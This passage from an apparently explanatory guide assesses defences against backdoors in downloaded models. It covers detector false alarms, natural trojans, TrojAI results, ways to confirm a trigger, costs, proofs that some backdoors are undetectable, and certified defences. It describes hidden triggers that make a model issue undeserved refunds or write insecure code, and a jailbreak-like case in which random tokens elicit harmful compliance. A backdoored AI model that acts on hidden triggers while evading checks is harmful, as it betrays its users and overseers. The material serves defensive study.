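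The bounds also assume that the tested models are independent examples of those a recipient might receive. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft made 39 of the 41 backdoored models from five base models, using the same trigger and planted response. Many differed only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. A recipient can therefore learn less about other backdoors from these 41 models than from 41 made by different attackers, and no formula for the bound corrects for this.

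### Why clean models set off alarms

Some false alarms come from ordinary mistakes, such as a classifier's tendency to confuse two road signs. Others come from adversarial examples. An adversarial example usually works on only one picture and a trigger works on many, so a detector that tests a candidate on only a few pictures can mistake one for the other.

The nearest equivalent in language models is a jailbreak. In the random-token test by Hughes and colleagues, the median token made one backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model backdoored to misjudge whether messages were safe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong verdict. They conclude that a string's high success rate shows that someone can elicit the behaviour, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. BAIT has a similar problem. In Microsoft's tests,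 it often selected texts that scored higher than the planted response, and a second language model was needed to assess which of them looked suspicious.

A model that follows instructions also has many harmless triggers. The forum post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes the model's language but isn't an attack. It argues that a defender has to know which behaviour to worry about, or the search will produce many false positives. The company already knows to worry about refunds that a ticket doesn't justify.

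Natural trojans are harder to dismiss, because they work on many inputs, as planted triggers do. Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for weaknesses resembling 20 known backdoor attacks (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022). They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture pushed about 94% of 50,000 test images into a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. The weaknesses came mainly from the make-up of the training data.

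Even if every clean model has such a weakness, detectors don't flag every clean model, because they miss most natural trojans too. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315.

### How common were natural trojans in TrojAI?

Estimates of how many clean TrojAI models have natural trojans differ widely. *EX-RAY* (2021), which introduced the check that dismisses triggers made of ordinary features, reports that up to 40% of 552 clean models in the programme's second round had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones. Reese and colleagues estimate 3% for the same round.

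The 40% and 3% figures measure different things. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and treated a clean model as a candidate for having a natural trojan if at least half of these detectors misclassified it. Candidates made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. Across all 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models were candidates, or about 7%. A model with a natural trojan that the best detectors had learned to ignore would count towards the 40% but not the 3%.

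The evaluators then looked for traits that the candidates shared, comparing them with 10,000 random groups of the same size. Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs. In one round of review classifiers, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. But neither pattern held in every round, and detectors didn't misclassify many of the other models with the same traits. The method also identifies only models that detectors misclassify, so it can't show that any of them has a natural trojan.

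A second experiment looked for the weaknesses directly. For each model in the last image-classification round, a program searched for patches that would make the model mislabel road signs. Large patches worked on clean and backdoored models alike. Small patches on the sign resembled the planted triggers, and on backdoored models some worked more than 80% of the time, but many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. The evaluators appear to conclude that no other small patch passed 80% (their sentence is garbled), while the planted triggers worked almost every time. They took this to mean that natural trojans had not distorted the programme's scores.

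Yet the same report concludes that these weaknesses often led to false positives. The choice of round may explain the contradiction. In the round with the patch experiment, only one of 108 clean models triggered false alarms in half the detectors, the lowest share in any of the 12 rounds. An experiment there could hardly show what caused the false alarms in rounds where the share was 14%. The 80% ceiling may not apply to other public models either, since the patch Tao and colleagues found worked 94% of the time.

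For language models there is no figure at all, because the experiments that Reese and colleagues report on them examined only planted backdoors.

### Is such an alarm an error?

Benchmarks count an alarm on a clean model as an error, which is right for some purposes. For example, a hub that bans an uploader because of a natural trojan punishes an innocent person. *EX-RAY* argues that natural trojans are inevitable and that nobody should blame the model's makers for them. On this view, users can keep such a model and use it with discretion.

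Tao and colleagues take the opposite view and compare natural trojans to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which are usually accidents too. An attacker who finds a natural trojan can use it without poisoning anything. Reese and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recognises buildings in aerial pictures. If schools in the training data usually have a playing field nearby and military bases usually don't, an army could disguise a base by building a football pitch next to it.

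Both views are reasonable, and which one applies depends on what the company wants to know. An alarm caused by a natural trojan is an error if the company wants to know whether its uploader is dishonest. The same alarm is a useful warning if the concern is whether a customer can get an undeserved refund by typing a certain phrase, and counting it as a false positive then makes the detector look worse than it is.

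The company's next step also depends on the cause. Whoever planted a trigger already knows it, so in that case the company should stop using the model and tell the hub. An attacker would first have to find a natural trigger, though anyone who downloads the weights can look for one. Switching to another model may not help, because the replacement probably has natural triggers of its own. Retraining might help, since Tao and colleagues removed the weaknesses they studied with less than a 2% loss in accuracy. Limiting the refunds that the model can issue by itself would help in either case.

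### Confirming an alarm

If a scanner recovers a trigger as well as giving a score, the company can test the alarm. Suppose the scanner returns "lavender invoice". The company takes 100 old tickets that don't deserve a refund and weren't used in the search, and runs each one with the phrase, without it, and with a control phrase such as "copper umbrella". It then repeats the test on a reference model. If the downloaded model issues 96 refunds with the phrase and one or two in each of the other conditions, while the reference model issues one or two in all three, the company has strong evidence that something in the downloaded version responds to that phrase.

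The original 8-billion-parameter model is a poor reference if it has never learned to handle tickets, because it might never issue a refund. A fairer reference is the same model after fine-tuning on the company's own tickets. Hughes and colleagues made similar controls for their benchmark by training a clean model for each backdoored one, using the same data without the poisoned examples.

Every alarm from Microsoft's scanner comes with a phrase to try, because the scanner raises an alarm only if one of its ten best candidate triggers clearly changes the model's output on a set of prompts. In one test, the phrase looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code that the model wrote. Microsoft counts this phrase as a variant of the trigger that also activates the backdoor. The phrase could equally exploit a natural weakness, and trying it on a clean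 copy of the model would help show which explanation is right.

A high rank on a list of candidates does not by itself show that a text is related to a backdoor, because every ranking has a top entry. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked 512 texts from a backdoored model by a measure of suspicion, the only text related to the backdoor came second, behind the number 13427 and ahead of a piece of arithmetic.

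The confirmation test has to reject nearly all false alarms. In the example with 100,000 models, the detector raised 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Even if all 90 backdoored models pass the test, no more than about five of the 4,995 clean ones can pass if confirmed alarms are to be right 95% of the time. Nobody has measured how often clean models pass such a test. A phrase that works on nearly every ticket in one model and never in the other is probably strong enough evidence to meet this standard, but a rise from 2% to 10% probably isn't.

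A second alarm from another detector is weaker evidence than the first. If the two detectors had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, the second alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1.8% to about 24%. But the clean models that triggered false alarms in half of TrojAI's detectors suggest that such mistakes often coincide.

The comparison with a reference model can mislead in both directions. A backdoor planted during pretraining would work in both models and look like a natural weakness of the whole family. The uploader's fine-tuning may also have created a natural trojan, perhaps because the training tickets included many refunds for lavender products. That weakness would appear only in the downloaded model and so look planted. Training text that the model leaks can help to distinguish the two cases. A dozen otherwise unrelated requests that all contain "lavender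 invoice" and end in a refund would be hard to explain as an accident.

Hughes and colleagues offer another possible test, which measures how far a candidate phrase disconnects the input from the weights that control the behaviour. Planted triggers tended to do this more than jailbreaks did, so the test removed most of the misleading candidates. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method section but uses 0.80 in its results, so the test needs a trial on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

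Many alarms will remain unconfirmed because weight analysis doesn't identify a trigger phrase to test, and searching for one may fail even when the backdoor is real. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did. If the company's search finds nothing, a backdoor becomes somewhat less likely, but how much less depends on how often the search would have found a real trigger of that kind.

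## What does a defence cost?

Scanning the company's 8-billion-parameter model would probably take about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU) and cost a few dollars. Other drawbacks can be much larger. Some methods need data or extra models to learn from, a repair can make a clean model less accurate, and somebody has to run the scans and investigate the alarms.

### Computing time and memory

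The 2,798 image experiments that Abad and colleagues completed took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. This average is a poor guide to any single method, because it covers datasets from handwritten digits to ImageNet-1K and includes defences that control training. It also leaves out failed runs, which a recipient would still have to pay for. Many ImageNet-1K runs reached a limit of 10 or 24 hours without finishing, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. AIBD and PDB were among the methods that did not finish within 10 hours.

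The reported experiments took about 78% of a year's computing allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, and preparation, including getting the code to work, used the rest. Some defences ran more slowly on clean models than on backdoored ones, perhaps because they keep searching or run extra checks when they find nothing. A recipient who expects mostly clean models should therefore time a defence on a clean one.

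TrojAI's run times look long because each covers many models. Reese and colleagues report how long the pipeline based on weight statistics took to evaluate all the models in a round. The last column below is based on the assumption that these are the test models.

| Round | Total run time | Test models | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First malware round | 613 seconds | 120 | 5 seconds |
| First game-playing round | 616 seconds | 238 | 3 seconds |
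| Question answering | 2,974 seconds | 240 | 12 seconds |
| Object detection | 123,545 seconds (34 hours) | 185 | 11 minutes |

Object detection took so long because the program extracted many more features and calculated eigenvalues for many blocks of weights. The time needed to calculate eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's width, so a matrix twice as wide takes about eight times as long. Despite the extra time, object detection was one of the pipeline's two least accurate rounds.

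Repairing language models took longer. Entries on TrojAI's mitigation leaderboard ran for between 16,115 and 68,276 seconds. These figures must also cover the whole test set, because NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* page lists 21 test models and allows one hour of computing for each, and the slowest entry took 19 hours. The entries therefore averaged between 13 and 54 minutes per model. The slowest entry also had the lowest Fidelity, 0.22, and its repaired models did no better on MMLU than random guessing.

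Microsoft calls its scanner efficient because it only runs the model forwards, but gives no scan time. The settings in *The Trigger in the Haystack* allow a rough estimate. The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model. It then tries each candidate trigger on three prompts, generating 10 tokens each time, and tests the best ten candidates on 24 more prompts, generating 32 tokens each time. If the leaked outputs average 200 tokens and yield 1,000 candidates, the total is

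510 × 200 + 1,000 × 3 × 10 + 10 × 24 × 32 ≈ 140,000 tokens

This takes about 47 minutes at 50 tokens a second, which is a cautious assumption for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Processing several prompts at once would be faster. Searching for backdoors that make the model write insecure code would take longer, because the final test generates up to 512 tokens per prompt.

BAIT's run time can't be estimated reliably from a model's parameter count alone. It also depends heavily on vocabulary size, because BAIT tries every token as a possible start of the planted response. In Microsoft's comparison, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, but finished on Llama models with 8 billion. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama's.

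Even a published run time can be ambiguous. *EntropyScan* (2026) describes a detector for models that process both images and text, and gives an average processing time of 4.371 seconds. The text suggests that this is the total for a standard set of 200 samples, but the results table labels it as time per sample. If the label is right, scanning a model takes nearly 15 minutes. Either time is practical for a single model, but someone planning to scan a whole hub would need to know which is correct.

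A scan is mostly one-off work, whereas a run-time filter adds work to every input. If the company receives 100,000 tickets a year and uses a text version of STRIP that makes 100 altered copies of each ticket, it has to run the model an extra ten million times a year.

### Data and extra models

A weight-analysis classifier has to learn from models known to be clean or backdoored, often called shadow models. To make its own set, the company would fine-tune, say, 150 copies of the original 8-billion-parameter model on clean support tickets and 150 on tickets that include a trigger. It would vary the triggers, planted responses and training settings, since a classifier trained on one kind of backdoor can miss others. It would then test every copy and train replacements for any with poor accuracy or a backdoor that doesn't work.

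Discarded models can add a lot to the cost. For one round of review classifiers, TrojAI's evaluators kept 2,664 models and had 15,464 left over, although some of those were surplus rather than failures.

The computing needed to train the set grows with the size of the model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the total is about

6 × number of shadow models × weights per model × training tokens per model

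Suppose each of the 300 copies trains on 10 million tokens, and a GPU performs 120 trillion useful operations a second. One copy then takes about 67 minutes, and the whole set takes about 330 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,000 at $3 an hour. The same set for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2,900 GPU-hours. A classifier for larger models may also need more than 300 examples.

Memory is often the harder limit. The company can run its model with little more than the 16 GB its weights occupy. Full fine-tuning with a common method also stores gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB. Each GPU that NIST used for TrojAI had 32 or 40 GB. Storing 300 finished models would take 4,800 GB, more than the whole TrojAI benchmark. Training adapters instead would save most of this memory and storage, but a classifier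 trained only on adapters might not detect a backdoor planted by full fine-tuning.

Whether a set of shadow models is worth training depends on how many similar models the recipient expects to check. The company would train 300 models to check one, but a hub with thousands of fine-tunes of one popular model could use the same set for all of them.

A defence can save computing time and still depend on training examples that take a lot of resources to produce. Tele-LoRA, a repair method from SRI's TrojAI team, runs a language model on harmless sentences and predicts an adapter that should suppress the backdoor. It avoids the backward pass of fine-tuning, which uses a lot of memory, and the network that predicts the adapter has only 30,000 adjustable parameters. But training that network requires language models with known backdoors.

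Clean data is usually cheaper than extra models, and a small amount can help a lot. PSMA, the run-time filter that SRI trained on road-sign classifiers, judged inputs correctly 81% of the time with one clean reference picture, 87% with ten and 90% with 300. The source of the pictures mattered more than increasing their number from ten to 300. When SRI took the 300 references from a different domain, attacks on the version that corrects activations succeeded 29% of the time instead of 18%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 97% to 90%.

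The company already has suitable tickets, although it may need to remove customers' personal details from them. Clean data would cost a hospital more. If a repair needed 5,000 labelled scans and a radiologist spent two minutes on each, labelling them would take about 167 hours, far longer than a computer is likely to take to run the repair.

### Accuracy lost on clean models

Repairing every downloaded model would avoid having to decide which ones are backdoored, but most are presumably clean, and repairing a clean model can only harm it or do nothing useful. Abad and colleagues measured the effect by running defences on image classifiers with no backdoor. The first row averages their four undefended network designs, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 72% to 91%.

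| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no backdoor | ImageNet-1K accuracy, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | No result |
| Scale-Up (a run-time filter) | 62.4% | 20.2% |

NAD did the least damage of the three repairs on CIFAR-100, but it still raised the error rate from about 20% to 32%. AIBD lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, leaving the classifiers only slightly better than guessing among 100 classes. The exact differences from the first row are uncertain because the default settings probably exaggerate the losses and the averages include only runs that finished, but AIBD's large loss is not in doubt.

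TrojAI's image results show that repair can harm a clean model more than a backdoored one. After simple weight pruning, backdoored classifiers labelled 71% of clean images correctly, while classifiers that never had a backdoor labelled only 51% correctly. After PSMA, clean classifiers were 91% or 98% accurate, depending on the version. Clean language models averaged between 23% and 59% on MMLU after repair, depending on the method.

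When planning, it is sensible to assume that a repair will reduce clean accuracy. Reese and colleagues say that it always does, but fine-tuning can improve an unfinished model.

The company can compare this loss with the harm it hopes to prevent. Let L be the yearly cost of the lost accuracy, p the chance that the model has a backdoor, and r the chance that the repair disables it. The repair is worthwhile only if the backdoor would otherwise cost more than

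L / (p × r)

a year. Suppose the repair makes the company missort an extra 2% of its 100,000 yearly tickets, and each of those 2,000 mistakes costs $2 to correct. L is then $4,000. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor and the repair works 80% of the time, a precautionary repair makes sense only if a backdoor would cost more than $5 million a year. After an alarm that raises the chance of a backdoor to 1.8%, the figure falls to about $280,000. Once the company has confirmed the trigger, it is about $5,000. All these inputs are invented, but the ratios between the results depend only on the chance of a backdoor. A repair is much easier to justify after an investigation than before one.

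### A budget for 200 models

Staff time is harder to estimate than computing time. Research software often needs its authors' supervision to run properly, as TrojAI's evaluators found, so the first few scans with a new tool may take days. After that, staff spend most of their time investigating alarms.

Suppose a bank screens 200 language models a year, and one in a thousand such models has a backdoor. The bank's detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The bank should expect about ten false alarms a year, though the number could easily range from 4 to 16 by chance.

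| Item | Assumption | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2 GPU-hours per model, including reruns; $3 per GPU-hour | 400 GPU-hours, or $1,200 |
| Running scans and recording results | 30 minutes of staff time per model; $100 per hour | 100 hours, or $10,000 |
| Investigating false alarms | 10 alarms at 8 hours each; $100 per hour | 80 hours, or $8,000 |

The figures in the middle column, the number of models, the error rates and the share of models with backdoors are all assumptions. On these assumptions, computing makes up about 6% of the $19,200 total. A scanner that ran twice as fast would save the bank $600 a year, while one with half as many false alarms would save $4,000.

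The estimate of eight hours per alarm is the least certain input. If the detector supplies a phrase to try and the bank already has a suitable reference model, two hours may be enough, and the ten investigations would take 20 hours a year. If the detector gives only a score, an engineer could spend a week on each alarm without settling it, which would take 400 hours a year. The false positive rate matters just as much. At 21%, the upper limit for Microsoft's scanner, the bank would have 42 false alarms a year, which would take 336 hours to investigate at eight hours each.

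The bank would receive about 0.2 backdoored models a year and catch about 0.18, or one every five or six years, so finding each backdoor would take about 1,000 hours of staff time. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, it would take about 110 hours. Whether 1,000 hours is too much depends on what the models do. That time would be hard to justify for a model that suggests titles for internal memos, but could be well worth spending on one that approves payments.

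Adding a second detector can raise or lower the number of alarms the bank investigates, depending on its rule for acting on them. Suppose the second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the bank investigates whenever either detector raises an alarm, it will have about 20 false alarms a year and catch 99% of backdoored models. If it investigates only when both raise an alarm, it will have one false alarm every two years but catch only 81%. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the bank should expect a smaller benefit from either rule.

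The bank could also reject every flagged model without investigating. That would save 80 hours a year but discard about ten good models. When a similar model is available from a more trusted source, replacing the flagged one may well take less than eight hours. If the supplier spent months training the model on data nobody else has, investigating it would probably take less time than replacing it.

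## Can a recipient get a guarantee?

The company might ask a security firm to guarantee that the downloaded model has no backdoor. Nobody could prove that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify which triggers count, what the model must not do when one appears, or which version of the model it covers. A provable claim would be narrower, such as "When this model file is run at 8 bits, adding up to three words to a ticket will never change which department the ticket is assigned to." That would not cover a topic used as a trigger, or a backdoor that issues a refund without changing the department.

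Even a guarantee for every possible input might not be enough, because it also has to specify the hardware running the model. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) examines backdoors that depend on that hardware, so the same input can produce different answers on different machines. Adding noise to every input disabled them, but only when the noise exceeded about 1,000 times the smallest step that the number format allows.

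### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. In its example, a bank pays another firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it.

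A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. If an efficient test flags 5% of clean models, it also flags 5% of backdoored ones, within a negligible difference, so by Bayes' rule an alarm leaves the odds of a backdoor virtually unchanged.

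What the theorem covers depends on what the defender can see.

| What the defender sees | Models covered | Assumption | What no efficient method can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ |
| All the weights and the training data | Two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard (for one kind); the planted clique problem is hard (for the other) | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

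A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions existing. The lattice problems involve finding short distances in grids with very many dimensions, and they underlie the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

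A customer who can only query a backdoored model could own the clean original, send both models any number of tickets, and never find one on which they differ. The company is in a better position because it has the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this kind of backdoor from someone who examines them. Their result for visible weights covers only networks with a random hidden layer, which are very different from an 8-billion-parameter language model.

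They also proved that anyone can rewrite a network, without changing its answers, so that further training by gradient descent has no effect on it. A recipient therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to disrupt an unknown backdoor. But the company would probably notice such a model, because training it on new tickets would never reduce its errors.

### Newer results for deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2022 results for visible weights, did not check whether someone without the key could cause equally serious errors. For one of the two kinds of network, an outsider can efficiently cause more serious errors than the owner of the key, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

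The newer theorem avoids this problem and applies to deep networks. It is also stronger, because even a defender with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell honest models from backdoored ones. The theorem limits the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest possible gap between a test's detection rate and its false positive rate. If the distance is 1%, a detector that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones.

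The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, its later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Unlike a refund trigger, the backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody else can efficiently find even one such pair.

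Bogdanov and colleagues also describe work from 2024 showing that backdoors in some language models can be undetectable even when the weights are visible. The work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it produces its answers. Known obfuscation methods of this kind are far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs. Another result, from 2026, covers pretrained image classifiers. None of these proofs applies to an ordinary language model fine-tuned to sort tickets.

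### Ordinary backdoors are not covered

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is right in the sense that no efficient method can catch every backdoor, but it doesn't imply that a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning is hard to find.

Some ordinary backdoors are easy to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that examines the weights without running the model. It ranked the exact trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two families of models. By the earlier formula, this supports a detection rate of at least 81% for backdoors of that kind. An attacker who planned for the method could defeat it, but doing so destroyed the backdoor about half the time.

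Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more general limit on how well an attacker can hide the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If the only trigger is "lavender invoice", the company can block it. But a rule such as "any ticket in a certain writing style" covers too many triggers to list, so the company has to reconstruct the rule itself.

Suppose the attacker trains a model on 500 tickets, each labelled according to whether it satisfies the secret rule. If the model responds correctly to new tickets, it has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with 500 labelled tickets of the same kind can run the same training and get a copy of the rule. If the attacker's model misses 3% of triggers and responds to 1% of other tickets, the defender can expect similar error rates. A rule too difficult for any defender to learn is therefore also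 too difficult for the attacker to plant in this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together on the rule that was learnable, and neither did better than chance on the one that was hard to learn.

The proof applies only if the attacker inserts the rule through the labels of poisoned examples. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers used in training, or tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which the company would have only after an incident or a successful search. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists, so the result doesn't give the company a way to scan models for backdoors.

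### When can a defender recognise a trigger?

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no classifier and the kind of input it will receive. One such input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the classifier's answer on the trigger while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which.

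With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of being wrong is at most roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is, by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Defence is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in ten million is easy to defend against in principle, but one that affects one in a thousand may not be.

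The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, trains a new classifier on them, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none of the affected inputs. The new classifier then usually gives the same answer as the original, backdoor-free classifier. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote corrects most errors caused by unlucky samples.

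This method can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class that a program can learn efficiently. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree needs only one check, because a rare exception must be at the end of an unusually long branch. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of practical size.

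The guarantee depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose their own, as the company's uploader could, the game would be too easy for them and no comparable guarantee would be possible. Even with a random trigger, a language model with billions of weights may have a VC dimension in the billions or more, so the guarantee would require the trigger to be extraordinarily rare.

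### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor may be removable even if it is undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparison with washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs without finding out which inputs they get wrong. Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, you can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results, which cancels out u. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and after 101 attempts with different values of u, the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time.

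The same approach works for models if the true answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose a price is a weighted sum of 100 measurements. To check one input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input, extrapolates from them to estimate the price at the input, and takes the median estimate over many lines. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the random points, so an attacker gains little by choosing the input. The defender needs no labelled data or access to the weights.

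The guarantee requires a very accurate model. In the basic version, the error can grow by a factor of 2,000 (20 times the number of measurements). To guarantee a price within $1,000 of the clean answer, the model therefore has to be within 50 cents of it for nearly all inputs. A second version reduces this growth if the true prices contain only harmless random noise.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove results for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, their method can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. In each case, the defender must know roughly what form the true answers take and how the inputs are distributed. The defender assumes nothing about the model's security and can check its accuracy on ordinary examples.

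Here the attacker can choose the trigger but not the task, almost the reverse of the run-time game. This is more realistic for the company, but the guarantee doesn't extend to its model because nobody knows a simple formula for sorting support tickets, let alone answering them. The practical repairs that do apply to language models have no such proof and can leave traces of the backdoor.

### Certified defences

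A certified defence has a proof that it works against every trigger within stated limits. Most use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes a vote among the answers. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input or the training data cannot alter the outcome. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, describes certification as an attempt to end the cycle in which attackers defeat each new defence. Reese and colleagues also call for more defences with reliable guarantees.

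An early example, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), tested its certificates on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed the idea for larger tasks. They add noise to the training set many times, train a separate model on each noisy copy, and let the models vote. The certificate guarantees, with high probability, that a given test picture gets the same label whether or not the attacker altered the training pictures, provided that

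√(Σ ‖δᵢ‖²) < R

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th poisoned picture and R is the certified limit. If the attacker adds a trigger of size d to r pictures, the left side is d√r. With R = 1, the certificate covers triggers up to size 0.1 in 100 pictures, but only up to 0.01 in 10,000.

The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong. It is also of little use to the company, because the defender has to control training and pay to train many models. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this cost, and also that their certificate doesn't cover triggers whose size this kind of measure can't capture.

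*CBD* (2023) certifies the detection of backdoored image classifiers instead. It computes a statistic for the finished model and compares it with the values for clean models to decide whether the model is suspicious. The table shows its results for random-pattern triggers up to size 0.75. The certified rate is the share of backdoored models for which the proof guaranteed detection.

| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Detection certified | False positive rate |
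|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

A trigger of size 0.75 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it could change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.014, or three to four steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A white three-by-three-pixel square on a black background has a size of about 5.2, so the classic sticker on a stop sign could easily exceed the limit. On TinyImageNet, the certified rate is also only four times the false positive rate. With only that certified rate as evidence, an alarm would raise the estimated risk of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 250.

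Other certificates cover only triggers above a minimum size. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that a defender can detect poisoned samples with such triggers, and argues that smaller ones rarely work. The proof assumes that adding noise to a triggered input makes the model less confident in the attacker's answer. A recipient comparing two "certified" defences therefore has to read the conditions, since one may cover only the triggers that the other leaves out.

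He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, address a situation closer to the company's. They assume that someone downloads a language model that was backdoored during pretraining and fine-tunes it for classification. Their method adds noise to the weights during fine-tuning, makes several noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, and randomly alters each incoming text, concentrating on the parts most likely to contain a trigger. The copies then vote on how to classify the text.

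Their certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same if an attacker changes no more than a certain share of the tokens. If that limit were 5% for a 100-token ticket, the guarantee would cover any trigger that takes up to five token changes to add, which probably includes "lavender invoice". It would not cover a topic that runs through the whole ticket. Because the guarantee applies only to labels, it could cover sorting tickets but not writing replies. He and colleagues report a larger certified limit than earlier methods. The company would still have to run several copies of its model and the search for suspicious passages on every ticket.

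All these methods trade accuracy for coverage. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that smoothing inputs with more noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. The defender also has to guess how large a trigger to expect, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. The noise needed to stop a large trigger may make the model useless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to smoothing a model from a malicious trainer. Smoothing gives the right answer only if the model is right about most nearby inputs. A malicious trainer can make a model wrong about an entire neighbourhood of inputs without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. The smoothed model's answers would then be consistent across that neighbourhood, as the certificate guarantees, but wrong. Before relying on a certificate, the company should find out what its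 proof assumes about how the model was trained.

### Signatures and training records

Evidence about a model's origin can provide a different kind of assurance. To create a digital signature, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. Changing a single weight would make the check fail.

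An attacker can sign a backdoored model, so a signature does not show that the model is clean. A valid signature on the original 8-billion-parameter model would help the company rule out a counterfeit, provided the company got the public key from a source it trusts. A signature from the unknown uploader would show only that the file came from whoever holds that uploader's key.

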